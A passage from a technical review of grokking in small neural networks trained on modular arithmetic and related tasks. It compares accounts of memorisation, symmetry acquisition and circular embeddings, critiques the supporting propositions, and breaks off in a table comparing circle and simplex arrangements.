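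At least one other property of the network changes along with commutativity at the moment of grokking. Tan and Huang fed the network noisy versions of the training inputs and computed the entropy of the similarities among its internal features. This entropy, which does not involve swapped pairs, also changed sharply when test accuracy rose. The same happened in a network they trained to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no commutative law.

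### Networks that learn commutativity first

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found the commutative stage that Tan and Huang had expected. They trained a one-block transformer on 33% of the table for p = 61. About a third of the test pairs were mirror pairs, and in eight of ten runs the network got 90% of these right within 240 to 520 updates, where an update is one training step on the whole training set. The other two runs took 711 and 1,615 updates. Accuracy on the no-mirror pairs rose much later, reaching 10% after a median of 1,800 updates, 50% after 3,500 and 90% after 5,400.

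Between updates 560 and 700, test accuracy on all pairs was between 27% and 34%. A network that had memorised its training pairs, applied commutativity and guessed on the rest would score about 33%. For most of the next few thousand updates, the network could answer b + a if it had trained on a + b, but it still failed on most of the remaining pairs.

A second experiment shows how closely the network treated a + b and b + a as the same sum. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan built a training set in which every pair came with its swap, so no test pair was a mirror pair. This set held 55% of the table but, counting both orders as one, had about 1,040 distinct sums, roughly as many as the random 33%. Accuracy on no-mirror pairs reached 10% after 1,900 updates, compared with 1,800 in the earlier experiment, although the later part of the rise was slower. When a set with every swap included held only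 33% of the table, it had 622 distinct sums, and the network did not generalise within 15,000 updates in the single run they tried. The start of generalisation seems to depend on the number of distinct sums, and the swapped copies add almost nothing.

It is not clear why commutativity came early here and late in Tan and Huang's ordinary runs. Both experiments used transformers, which Kvinge and colleagues point out have an advantage in learning this rule, because they use the same embedding for a symbol in either position and only the information about position differs. That advantage therefore doesn't explain the different timing by itself. The experiments differed in the modulus and the training algorithm, and either could matter. Tan and Huang followed the setup of Nanda and colleagues, while Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used updates of fixed length that move the weights equally along every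 direction of the gradient.

The early commutative stage is a problem for Hwang and Park's claim about timing. If symmetry acquisition begins when a network learns commutativity, it began by about update 500 in most of these runs, and the networks still got most of the test set wrong 2,000 updates later. Their account could still hold if symmetry acquisition lasts until the network also obeys associativity. But with true inner sums, the associativity violation is little more than another measure of test error, so the claim would be true almost by definition. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) provides an even simpler case, a network that adds the two embeddings before any other computation. Its output is the same for a + b and b + a throughout training, and it still generalises late.

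### Agreement that accuracy does not explain

None of these measurements fully separates commutativity from correctness, since a mirror pair passes only when its answer is right. Kvinge and colleagues avoided this problem by using only swapped pairs with both orders in the test set. They trained five transformers, each with four attention layers and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, on 80% of the addition table mod 100, which leaves about 200 such pairs.

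The control was the agreement rate between any two test sums with the same correct answer, such as 20 + 30 and 41 + 9. If a network gets half of its test sums right and its errors are random, accuracy alone produces about 25% agreement, both on these controls and on swapped sums such as 20 + 30 and 30 + 20. If agreement is 60% on swapped sums and 25% on the controls, the network must be treating swaps differently.

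Agreement was misleadingly high in the first few passes. Both rates then fell, but agreement on swapped pairs fell much less and recovered sooner. Both ended near 100% as the networks became accurate. Kvinge and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the networks handle swaps by a separate mechanism from the one that recognises equal sums. The result has the same direction as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's, though the gap in time is smaller.

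The comparison does not remove every effect of accuracy. Swapped pairs contain the same two numbers, while 20 + 30 and 41 + 9 have none in common. If a network learns sums involving 20 before sums involving 41, it will tend to get 20 + 30 and 30 + 20 right at about the same time, even if it has not learned that order is irrelevant. A cleaner measure would take only the swapped pairs on which both answers are wrong and count how often the two answers match. Random errors would match about 1% of the time, and accuracy could hardly explain a much higher rate.

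The experiment in which Kvinge and colleagues withheld one number from training comes close to this. Agreement on sums with that number fell after the first few passes, as before, but this time it did not recover. It stayed above 1%, the level for independent guesses, which may mean that something the network learned carried over to the new number. But agreement would also exceed 1% if the network mostly gave the same few answers whenever it met an unfamiliar symbol.

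The failure to recover is more informative, because commutativity requires no knowledge of the number involved. Someone who has never seen the symbol 37 can still know that 37 + 5 equals 5 + 37. A network that had learned commutativity as a general rule could apply it to any symbol, but these networks could not do so reliably. What they learned seems to depend on training on sums with that particular number. Kvinge and colleagues describe the evidence from each of their tests as relatively weak and conclude that the networks have some notion of commutativity but not a robust one.

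They found even less evidence that networks learn other algebraic rules separately. Accuracy on sums with 0 followed overall accuracy closely, and no network could reliably answer g + 0 for a number g that it had not trained on. Accuracy within subgroups, such as the multiples of 5 mod 100, also followed overall accuracy. Hwang and Park call the existence of an identity element easy for a network to learn and do not track it, so we can't tell from their curves whether networks learn it early.

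These networks may not have grokked in the strict sense, because they trained on 80% of the table, and large training sets leave little delay before test accuracy rises. The study therefore shows which of two kinds of agreement came first, but not when either appears during a long plateau.

### A timing test that could fail

To find out whether symmetry comes before accuracy, an experimenter would have to measure symmetry where correct answers cannot produce it. For the whole rule, the experimenter can also use only wrong answers, by taking two test pairs that have the same sum and that the network both gets wrong, and checking whether it gives them the same wrong answer. Some agreement will come from the network favouring certain answers, so the experimenter should subtract the rate at which wrong answers agree for pairs with different sums. If the difference rises during the plateau, the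 network has begun to group pairs by their sum before it can give the correct sum, which would be evidence that it acquires a symmetry first. If the difference stays near zero until test accuracy rises, a falling violation reflects the disappearance of errors.

Counting how often the top answers differ, as well as computing KL divergence, would show whether a change in the violation comes only from a change in the network's confidence. The experimenter would also need to define the end of symmetry acquisition from the violation curve alone. Otherwise, they could extend that stage to include the moment of perfect accuracy in any run.

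A forecast also needs a threshold chosen on one set of runs and tested on another. The second set should include runs at training fractions low enough that some networks never generalise. The results would be the lead times and the number of false alarms, compared with the same figures for a simple baseline such as the step number.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan worked in roughly this way on a different question. They used development runs to choose their settings and a window of training, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before drawing 20 fresh initialisations and training sets for a network with one hidden layer and p = 31. To test whether the network's hidden features became useful before its own answers were right, they fitted a separate output layer to those features at intervals, using only training pairs. This extra layer first recorded 90% test accuracy at update 6,500 in every run. The network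 itself reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, about 3,100 to 5,200 updates later. For deeper networks, they decided beforehand that at least 37 of 40 runs had to meet their criterion. Only 34 runs met it with two hidden layers, and they reported that depth as falling short.

In all 30 of the main transformer runs, by contrast, the same kind of extra output layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network did, typically by 500 to 1,200 updates. A symmetry measure could differ just as much between architectures, so testing it on one kind of network would not be enough.

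## Memorisation and the changes inside the network while test accuracy is still low

In Hwang and Park's sequence, the network memorises first and the symmetry violation falls only afterwards. Whether this describes the plateau depends on when memorisation ends and on what else changes in the network while most of its test answers are still wrong.

### When memorisation ends

Hwang and Park mark memorisation by perfect training accuracy, but add that the stage can continue afterwards while the training loss keeps falling. They say symmetry acquisition follows "sufficient memorization", but don't specify what loss would be sufficient. Unlike perfect accuracy, which is reached at a definite step, falling loss gives memorisation no natural end, because cross-entropy reaches zero only if the right answer has a probability of exactly 1.

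This is also why training continues, though the loss changes the weights less and less. At each step it raises the right answer's logit in proportion to 1 minus that answer's probability, a factor that falls from 0.35 to 0.01 as the probability rises from 0.65 to 0.99. Weight decay does not fade like this, because it depends only on the size of the weights. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes the result for addition mod 97. Some settings of the weights give a low loss only on the training pairs, others give a low loss on the test pairs too, and continued training can move a network from the first kind of setting to the second.

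It is less clear why this movement should lead towards symmetry. Hwang and Park suggest that the network learns commutativity and associativity from repeated examples of them in its training data. But a network that has memorised both 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 already gives them the same answer, and the training loss doesn't depend on its answers to unseen pairs. Training can change those answers only indirectly, through weights that the network uses for both training and test pairs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's finding that swapped copies add almost nothing to a training set also counts against Hwang and Park's explanation.

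Memorisation can lower test accuracy. In a run that He and colleagues describe, test accuracy fell from 5% to 0% as training accuracy rose. Random guessing would get a few pairs right, so the network had learned something from its training pairs that misled it on the test pairs.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that memorisation is a basic stage of grokking. It reports a delayed, abrupt improvement in a linear network that cannot memorise its noisy training data. On this view, a network learns the components of a task one after another, and appears to memorise while it has learned only some of them. However, the experiment lacks the large gap between training and test performance that defines ordinary grokking, so it may show a different phenomenon with a similar curve.

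### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues' trained transformer adds with five frequencies out of a possible 56, which makes it possible to go back to earlier checkpoints and ask how much of the network's output already came from those five. Nanda and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They recorded the logits for all 12,769 input pairs. For each candidate answer c, this gives a table of 113 × 113 numbers.
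2. They rewrote each table as a sum of waves in a and b, using a two-dimensional Fourier transform. Nothing is lost in this step, and adding the waves gives back the table.
3. For the *restricted loss*, they kept a constant and the 20 waves that belong to the five frequencies (four products of sines and cosines for each), set the rest to zero, and computed the loss from what remained.
4. For the *excluded loss*, they did the reverse. They removed the waves of the five frequencies, kept everything else, and computed the loss on the training pairs.

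A low restricted loss means the five frequencies are enough to give good answers. The excluded loss measures how well the network would do on its training pairs without those frequencies. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern across the table, so they should be spread thinly over thousands of waves, and removing a few waves should hardly affect them.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
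|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memorisation** | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| **Circuit formation** | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| **Cleanup** | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

(A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one computation, and an epoch here is one pass through the training set.) In the first phase, the excluded loss falls along with the ordinary training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the five frequencies. In the second phase, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises. The network still gets its training examples right, but its answers depend more and more on those frequencies. Its squared weights shrink over the same period, which is why Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives this phase.

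Weight decay also drives cleanup. The circle-based method needs less weight than storing some 3,800 separate answers. Until that method works well, removing the memorised answers would raise the training loss. Afterwards they only add to the weights, so weight decay removes them. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, the last phase, after the general method has formed. Deleting every wave outside the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70% even in the finished network, so some harmful residue remained.

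Test accuracy can jump even when the general method and the memorised part change slowly. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the general method puts the right answer's logit g above the other 112, and the memorised part adds a random number with standard deviation 1 to each logit. The network then answers correctly about 8% of the time if g is 1, 31% if g is 2, and 91% if g is 4. Halving the random numbers has the same effect as doubling g. Accuracy therefore stays low for much of the time the general method is growing, and rises steeply once g exceeds the largest of the random numbers.

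The restricted loss also keeps falling throughout cleanup, so the general method is still getting stronger while the memorised part disappears. The phases are best read as periods when one process dominates.

Researchers derive these measures from the mechanism in the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, a practical limitation that the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes for progress measures in general. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues also note that they have no theory that predicts when the jump will happen.

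### Two placings of the same jump

Hwang and Park use nearly the same network and settings for addition as Nanda and colleagues, so the two ways of dividing training into phases can be compared directly. Both begin with memorisation, but Nanda and colleagues place the jump in test accuracy in the cleanup phase, while Hwang and Park place it in the symmetry acquisition phase.

In Nanda and colleagues' terms, a natural explanation for the falling symmetry violation is that the memorised part of the output becomes small relative to the part produced by the general method. The general method scores each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which depends on a and b only through their sum, so its part of the output has every symmetry of addition from the time it first appears. The memorised part has none of these symmetries, so while it is large, two pairs with the same sum will often get different answers.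 In the arithmetic example with g = 2, the network already contains a perfectly symmetric component, yet it gets most test pairs wrong and would show a high violation.

If that is right, Hwang and Park are correct about when the measured violation falls, but "acquisition" is a misleading name for the fall. The network would have acquired its symmetric component gradually, over thousands of epochs of plateau, and the violation would fall mostly because the network loses its memorised answers. Their curves can't distinguish the two readings, because the violation is a property of the whole output.

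The accounts disagree more directly about weight decay. For Hwang and Park it becomes the dominant influence only in the last stage, after test accuracy is perfect. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the squared weights drop sharply during cleanup, the same phase in which test loss collapses, and the weights become concentrated on a few frequencies in that phase too. So the jump and the contraction that Hwang and Park put in successive stages overlap in this run. (The restricted loss comes from the network's output, so it doesn't reveal what shape the embeddings have at that point.)

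In reply, Hwang and Park point to their runs without weight decay, which also reached perfect test accuracy. Those runs are weak evidence about what ends a long plateau, because they trained a two-layer network on 80% of the addition table, and there is usually little delay in that setting. Nanda and colleagues trained on a smaller fraction of the data and found that reducing weight decay made grokking take much longer.

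### Agreement between units

A single run with five known frequencies is limited evidence about the plateau. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) measured hidden structure in 180 runs of two-layer transformers. Sixty of those runs used multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113, with 20 runs for each prime, and trained on 30% of the multiplication table.

Using the measure requires knowing what kind of pattern to look for, but not which frequency a network will learn. For each of the 512 hidden units in the first layer, Sivasankar averages the unit's activation over all input pairs with the same answer. This gives one number per answer, and together these numbers are called the unit's profile. Sivasankar then finds the wave that best fits each profile.

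For multiplication, the waves appear only if the answers are in the right order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2, starting from 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents, so 2 × 4 = 2¹ × 2² = 2³, which is 3 modulo 5. Sivasankar calls this order by exponent the discrete-log order and compares it with the natural order 1, 2, 3, 4 and with random orders.

Each unit then counts as a vote for its strongest frequency. If s is the share of units with the most popular frequency and n is the number of frequencies, the score is

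(s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

The score is 1 when all units share a frequency and 0 when they are spread evenly across the frequencies. A run "synchronises" when the score reaches 0.5, which for p = 59 means that about 52% of the units share one frequency. Under the stricter rule, the score must stay there for 500 steps. Sivasankar counts the training set as memorised at 99% training accuracy, and a run as grokked at 95% accuracy on unseen pairs.

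The table shows when the lasting agreement began. Its last row is for a different task, composing permutations of five objects, which form the group S5. In that task, building blocks called irreducible representations take the place of the waves.

| Task | Before memorisation was complete | During the plateau | At or after grokking | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiplication, p = 59** | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
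| **Multiplication, p = 97** | 0 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| **Multiplication, p = 113** | 1 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| **Permutations (S5)** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

For the two smaller primes, structure became visible during the plateau in 35 of the 39 runs that synchronised, on average 1,960 steps before grokking for one prime and 1,237 for the other. For p = 113, it became visible during the plateau in 12 of 20 runs, on average only 405 steps before grokking. Those networks grokked early, between steps 2,500 and 3,300, and Sivasankar has no explanation for the weaker result.

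The S5 row suggests that memorisation and the growth of structure can proceed together, which is hard to reconcile with any strict sequence of stages. In half of the runs, the units had organised before the network finished fitting its training set at step 900. Chance agreement at the start doesn't explain this, because only two of the 20 networks began above the threshold, and both fell well below it by the first checkpoint before synchronising again at steps 300 and 400.

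Agreement can be high even when the network treats pairs with the same answer differently, because averaging over those pairs cancels much of the variation between them. The measure can therefore detect a common pattern while the symmetry violation is still large. In this respect the study fits Nanda and colleagues' account, in which a general component grows while the network still relies on memorised answers.

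### Why a lead over grokking proves little

Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked. This supports the first step in Hwang and Park's order, although the result is unsurprising because researchers choose training fractions that produce a plateau. It also means that anything that changes while a network fits its training set will come before grokking, whether or not it is related to generalisation. On average, memorisation preceded grokking by a wider margin than agreement between units did.

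Comparing different orders of the same answers avoids this problem, because the network and its moment of memorisation are the same for every order. The score passed the threshold earlier in discrete-log order than in either other order in all 60 multiplication runs, and in 59 under the stricter rule. Part of that lead came from the fixed threshold, since untrained networks already score higher in discrete-log order. When Sivasankar required an equal rise above each order's untrained level, discrete-log order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs at every prime. The early agreement therefore reflects the structure of multiplication and is more than a by-product of fitting examples.

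The step at which a run synchronises is a poor predictor of when it will generalise. Across all nine tasks, the rank correlation between that step and the step at which the run grokked was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. For multiplication modulo 97, it was −0.08. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronisation and grokking varied more from run to run than the grokking step itself did, so adding a typical gap to the synchronisation step would not give a useful forecast.

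One possible reason is that the remaining delay depends on how fast weight decay removes the memorised answers, and a measure of shared structure does not measure that speed. Sivasankar mentions this possibility, but the supporting experiments come from an earlier version of the paper and the revision does not repeat them.

That earlier version called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking. Sivasankar withdraws the claim because the experiment behind it changed weight decay after the units had synchronised and never manipulated synchronisation itself. Sivasankar also no longer describes the measure as the earliest available predictor. In one earlier run on addition, removing the layer that the study measures lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. Synchronisation may therefore accompany the main computation without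 carrying it out.

### A slow encoder

Both of these measures require knowing the algebra of the task. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) used measures that require only the correct labels. They split each network into an encoder and a readout. The encoder is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input pair into a vector. The readout is the last layer, which turns that vector into logits.

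The vectors for pairs with the same answer form a cloud. To measure how well the encoder separates the clouds, Chou and colleagues project them onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary can still divide one cloud from another. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which a boundary can do this in half of the random projections. A lower critical dimension means the encoder has separated the answers more cleanly.

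They trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, permutations of five objects, and sparse parity (deciding whether a hidden set of three bits contains an odd or even number of ones). The critical dimension fell gradually for every combination of task and architecture. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already completed between 20% and 80% of its total fall on training examples, and between 5% and 50% on test examples, depending on the combination. This contradicts a strict form of the "lazy-to-rich" account, in which the encoder barely changes until grokking starts.

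The figures for test examples are more relevant, and they vary widely. If half of the improvement came before the rise, that would be substantial hidden progress, but 5% is close to none. The count also starts at the first training step, so it includes changes made while the network was still memorising.

Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to the readout adapting quickly to the training examples while the encoder is slower to develop features that work for all examples. As evidence, they measured how closely the similarities between the encoder's vectors match the labels, which determines how quickly a new readout would begin to learn from those vectors. The match was much better for training examples than for test examples. This gap was usually largest between the end of memorisation and the start of the rise in test accuracy, and it shrank as the network generalised. It was much smaller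 in comparable runs without grokking. The measure shows directly that the encoder sorts training pairs better than test pairs, but it is only indirect evidence that the readout is biased, because it doesn't use the readout's weights.

The study's addition results also bear on commutativity, although it was not designed to test this. The dataset contains only pairs with a > b, so no network ever received both a + b and b + a, yet the networks still grokked. Their low test accuracy during the plateau therefore did not come from a failure to transfer answers from b + a to a + b.

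The network's internal representations can also get worse while test accuracy stays flat. Chou and colleagues repeated a known example of grokking in which a network with greatly enlarged initial weights trains on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Before test accuracy rose, the critical dimension went up, and a new readout fitted to the encoder's vectors did worse and worse. Using normal initial weights and more training images removed both this deterioration and the delay in test accuracy.

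### A plateau with almost no warning

For one task, the restricted loss gives hardly any advance warning that test accuracy will rise. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained a network to decide whether two integers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). The network had four hidden layers and trained on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. In one typical run, it fitted the training pairs by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only around epoch 9,600.

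The correct rule for this task forms a checkerboard over the table of pairs. Lin and Wang kept only a constant and the part of the network's output that matched the checkerboard, then computed the loss on test pairs. In the four runs they examined, this restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did.

The task itself explains some of the difference from modular addition, where a network can build up several frequencies, each a distinct part of the solution. A checkerboard is a single pattern, and the restricted output has the same size for every pair, equal to the average across the whole table of how much the network's logits favour the right answer. The measure can't fall much until the logits favour the right answers on average, and by then the test loss is likely to improve as well.

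Lin and Wang also looked for the checkerboard in the activations of the network's last hidden layer. It was nearly absent during the plateau and grew only around the time test accuracy rose. So there is no sign, at least in that layer, of a general method that was mostly complete but hidden by memorised answers.

The selection of runs may exaggerate the contrast. Of 1,000 initial runs, 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy, and 105 met all the conditions for inclusion. These conditions included a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a rise from 55% to 75% test accuracy in under 1,000 epochs. A network that built the rule slowly might well show a slower rise and fail the second of these. The four runs show that a long plateau can pass without an early fall in the restricted loss, but not how often this happens.

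The network was nonetheless changing during that time. Lin and Wang copied it at many points in the plateau, raised or lowered each copy's weight decay by up to 5% for 500 epochs, restored the old value, and recorded when the copy generalised. Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change had no consistent relation to when the copy generalised. From the middle onwards, raising the weight decay reliably made copies generalise earlier and lowering it made them generalise later, in proportion to the change. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% test accuracy.

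They also took each copy and the undisturbed network at the point where each reached 95% test accuracy, and averaged their weights in varying proportions. When the disturbance came early, the averaged networks had a high test loss, which suggests that the copies had reached a different kind of solution. When the disturbance came later, the loss barely rose. By that stage, a brief change in weight decay mostly affected how soon the network reached a solution rather than which solution it reached.

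Shrinking weights were not the cause, at least not in any simple way, since the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau. In 16 unselected runs on addition modulo 67, Lin and Wang found the same orderly response to weight decay before test accuracy rose, but in those runs the weights were already shrinking.

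## Geometric organisation and why symmetry might produce it

In Hwang and Park's last stage, weight decay pulls the embeddings into a low-dimensional shape that mirrors the task. This geometric organisation requires the vectors to occupy few dimensions and to be arranged in a way that fits the task. For example, 113 points scattered at random over a plane would occupy only two dimensions, but their arrangement would be useless for addition.

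### Effective dimension

Hwang and Park count dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that explains the most remaining variance, and so on. The effective dimension is the number of these directions, called principal components, that each explain more than 1% of the variance.

If a network puts its 113 symbols on one circle, two components each explain 50% of the variance and the effective dimension is 2. Five circles of equal size, each in its own pair of dimensions, give an effective dimension of 10. Random embeddings of 128 numbers, like an untrained network's, have an effective dimension of about 40, because by chance some directions explain nearly four times as much variance as the average direction.

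The 1% cut-off can make the effective dimension misleading when vectors are spread evenly. If all 113 symbols are equally far apart, each of the 112 components explains 0.89% of the variance, so none counts and the effective dimension is 0. With 97 symbols, each of the 96 components would explain 1.04%, so all would count and the effective dimension would be 96. A low count is therefore good evidence of compression only if the components that count explain most of the variance.

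Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, found that another common measure of dimension fails on these shapes. It uses the ratio between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. On a circle of evenly spaced symbols the two distances are equal, so the ratio is always 1 and the formula reduces to 0/0. Adding random noise produces a number, but that number depends heavily on the amount of noise. For p = 47, the estimate was 65 with noise of 0.001 and 1.76 with noise of 0.1. Principal components avoid this problem because they don't depend on which points are neighbours.

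### The shapes and their formulas

For the modular operations, the first two components show the symbols roughly on a circle, and later pairs show further circles. With p = 5 and frequencies 1 and 2, the symbol 3 is at 216° on the first circle and at 72° on the second, so its position has four coordinates. Moving through the symbols in order from 0 to 4 and back to 0 traces a single closed curve that goes once around the first circle and twice around the second. Hwang and Park call such a curve a closed helix.

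In the other tasks, the embeddings recover the layout of the graph, such as a path or a grid, or arrange people in a grid by their attributes. "Low-dimensional" is relative here, since representing the 128-corner hypercube faithfully takes seven dimensions.

The circle for addition has a shorter formula in complex numbers, where a point at angle θ is e^(iθ) and multiplying two points adds their angles:

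φ(a) = e^(2πiqa/p),

where q is the frequency. A network can multiply two points to add, since φ(a)·φ(b) = φ(a + b), and divide them to subtract. For (a + b)² and (a + b)³ it can use the same circle and apply the power when it reads off the answer.

Multiplication also fits on a circle if the symbols are in discrete-log order, which is 1, 2, 4, 3 for p = 5. With ind(x) for the exponent, or discrete logarithm, of x (here 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn), the embedding is

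φ(x) = e^(2πiq·ind(x)/(p − 1)).

With q = 1, this puts 1 at 0°, 2 at 90°, 4 at 180° and 3 at 270°. Multiplying 3 by 4 corresponds to adding 270° and 180°, which gives 450°, or 90°. That is the position of 2, which matches 12 mod 5 = 2.

Hwang and Park's printed formula divides by p, but it should divide by p − 1, because this circle has only p − 1 symbols and has to close after p − 1 steps. Dividing by p would make each step 72°, putting 4 at 144° and 3 at 216°. Those angles add up to 360°, which would give 3 × 4 = 1 instead of 2.

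The missing symbol is 0, which has no discrete logarithm because it is not a power of any other number. A network must handle products with 0 in some other way. For p = 113, these products fill 225 of the table's 12,769 cells, so a network could have a perfect circle for multiplication and still get up to 1.8% of the table wrong. In the renamed version, a + ab + b, the missing symbol is p − 1.

The choice of frequency also matters more for multiplication than for addition. For addition mod a prime p, any frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives each of the p symbols its own position. For multiplication mod 5, a frequency of 2 would put 1 and 4 at one point and 2 and 3 at another. A network with that circle would need a second circle to tell 1 from 4 and 2 from 3.

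### From two laws to a circle

Hwang and Park's explanation for the circle in modular addition has five steps, the last two of which form their Proposition 7.1:

1. After symmetry acquisition, the network's addition is commutative and associative.
2. It also has an identity element and inverses, which they consider easy to learn and leave out of the analysis.
3. The p symbols lie on a continuous line from 0 to p whose ends are joined, and addition works for every point on that line.
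4. This space is therefore a one-dimensional compact abelian group. (Compact means, roughly, that it is bounded and has no missing points.)
5. The only such group is the circle, which can wind around several circles at once. The symbols must therefore lie on a closed helix.

The third step already assumes the conclusion, because a line with its ends joined is a circle. The addition table defines 2 + 3 but not 2.5 + 3, and the network stores p separate vectors with nothing between them. The symbols and their table already form a compact abelian group, but it is zero-dimensional, and Proposition 7.1 doesn't apply to it.

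The proposition also needs the space to be connected, a condition that appears only in the proof. Without it, the space could be two separate circles, which can also form a one-dimensional compact abelian group. Even a connected group of this kind need not be a circle, since it could be a tangled space called a solenoid. Requiring the group to be a smooth curve would exclude solenoids.

The proposition also doesn't show that the network's vectors form a round, evenly spaced circle. A circle in this mathematical sense can be stretched or bent, so a crumpled loop with its symbols bunched together would also satisfy the proposition. The formula for φ spaces the symbols evenly, but the proof doesn't show that a network must use it.

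A stronger result follows from assuming that adding 1 to a symbol always moves its embedding by the same rotation of the whole space. Apart from a constant shared by all symbols, the embeddings must then be evenly spaced around circles, one for each frequency in a set that Kam and colleagues call S. This result does not require points between the symbols. However, it assumes that the embeddings themselves have the symmetry, whereas Hwang and Park's violation measures only the network's output. A network with patternless embeddings could still add correctly if its later layers stored the answers.

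### Distances and rankings

Proposition 7.2 covers paths and rings. It assumes that the embedding places the nodes on a line or a circle, that neighbours are 1 apart, and that the distances obey the triangle equality. Suppose a path has three nodes, with the first at 0 and the second at 1. The third is 1 away from the second, so it must be at 0 or 2. The triangle equality requires it to be 2 away from the first, so it is at 2. The same argument places any further nodes at 3, 4 and so on.

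The symmetry matters here because it stops the path from folding back on itself. However, the even spacing comes from assuming that neighbours are 1 apart, and the low dimension comes from assuming that the nodes are on a line. The training task imposes neither assumption. The network has to choose the right distance from a list of possible answers, which doesn't require the embeddings to be that distance apart.

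The proof for rings also wrongly lets the circle's circumference be much larger than the number of nodes. For example, 64 nodes that are 1 apart close into a ring only if the circumference is 64. With that correction, the argument works as it does for paths.

Proposition 7.3, on comparisons, proves less. It assumes that the embedding places people on a line, with each person below the next in the ranking, and that the embedding preserves transitivity. It concludes that the people form a grid. But positions on a line are transitive whatever the network has learned. If the first person is below the second and the second is below the third, the first is below the third. The assumption about neighbours therefore fixes the whole order without the symmetry.

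The conclusion also gives only the order of positions, not their spacing. Positions of 0, 1 and 100 satisfy every condition, but they are too unevenly spaced to form a grid. The actual task includes questions about whether two people are the same age, which could help to line people up in rows and columns but don't fix the distance between rows. Hwang and Park describe their analysis of graphs and comparisons as partial and state that it assumes a low-dimensional space.

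### Symmetric vectors in many dimensions

Symmetry doesn't force embeddings into few dimensions. For example, suppose each symbol's embedding is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0 everywhere else. Adding 1 to every symbol shifts the entries of each vector by one position, with the last wrapping around to the first. This preserves all distances and angles between the vectors, so the embeddings respect every cyclic shift. But they span p dimensions and are all equally far apart.

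Kam and colleagues prove that this arrangement is also made of circles. If the set S contains every available frequency, the symbols form a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron to higher dimensions. One-hot vectors have the same shape once their average is subtracted.

With p = 5 there are two frequencies. On a circle of radius 1 with frequency 1, the distance from 0 to 1 is 1.18 and the distance from 0 to 2 is 1.90. With frequency 2, the two distances swap. Combining the circles makes both distances √5, or 2.24, so the other four symbols are all equally far from 0.

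A network can add perfectly with such embeddings. If it uses all 56 frequencies for p = 113 and gives them equal weight, the sum of the cosines cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer. This network would be commutative and associative, yet its embeddings would fill 112 dimensions, so compression needs some further cause.

Trained networks differ in how many circles they use. Nanda and colleagues' transformer relied on five of 56 frequencies. Kam and colleagues trained two-layer networks whose neurons square their input, and at large widths these networks used nearly all the available frequencies. Kam and colleagues suggest that squaring makes it easier for a network to use additional frequencies.

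*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a similar network. Under idealised training from random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single frequency. The frequency varies between neurons, and across many neurons the frequencies are evenly represented, so the network as a whole has many circles. Because the network trains on the complete table, the result covers the features it learns but not how it generalises.

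Hwang and Park do attribute compression to a cause, saying that weight decay selects solutions with small weights from those that respect the symmetries. Their stronger wording leaves out weight decay. They promise to explain why symmetry "necessarily induces" the geometry, and the abstract on the ICML page describes task symmetries as "inducing structured geometries in representation space". The one-hot example contradicts the claim that symmetry necessarily induces the geometry, but not the claim that includes weight decay.

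### When a circle is cheaper than a simplex

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, calculate when compression is advantageous. They compare two arrangements of the vectors in a network's last layer, which has one vector for each possible answer. In the first, a simplex, all the vectors are equally far apart. The theory of neural collapse predicts this shape for a classifier whose classes have no special relation to one another. In the second, the vectors are evenly spaced around a circle.

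The total cost of an arrangement is its cross-entropy loss plus λ times a norm, where λ is the strength of regularisation. Tan and colleagues use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. There is one singular value for each dimension that the vectors occupy, and it measures how strongly they extend in that dimension. For 97 classes the figures are:

| | Circle | Simplex |
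|---|---|---|
| **Dimensions** | 2 | 96 |
| **Singular values** | two of 6.96 | 96 of 1.005 |
| **Nuclear norm** | 13.93 | 96.50 |
| **Loss above that of the simplex** | 0.236 | 0 |

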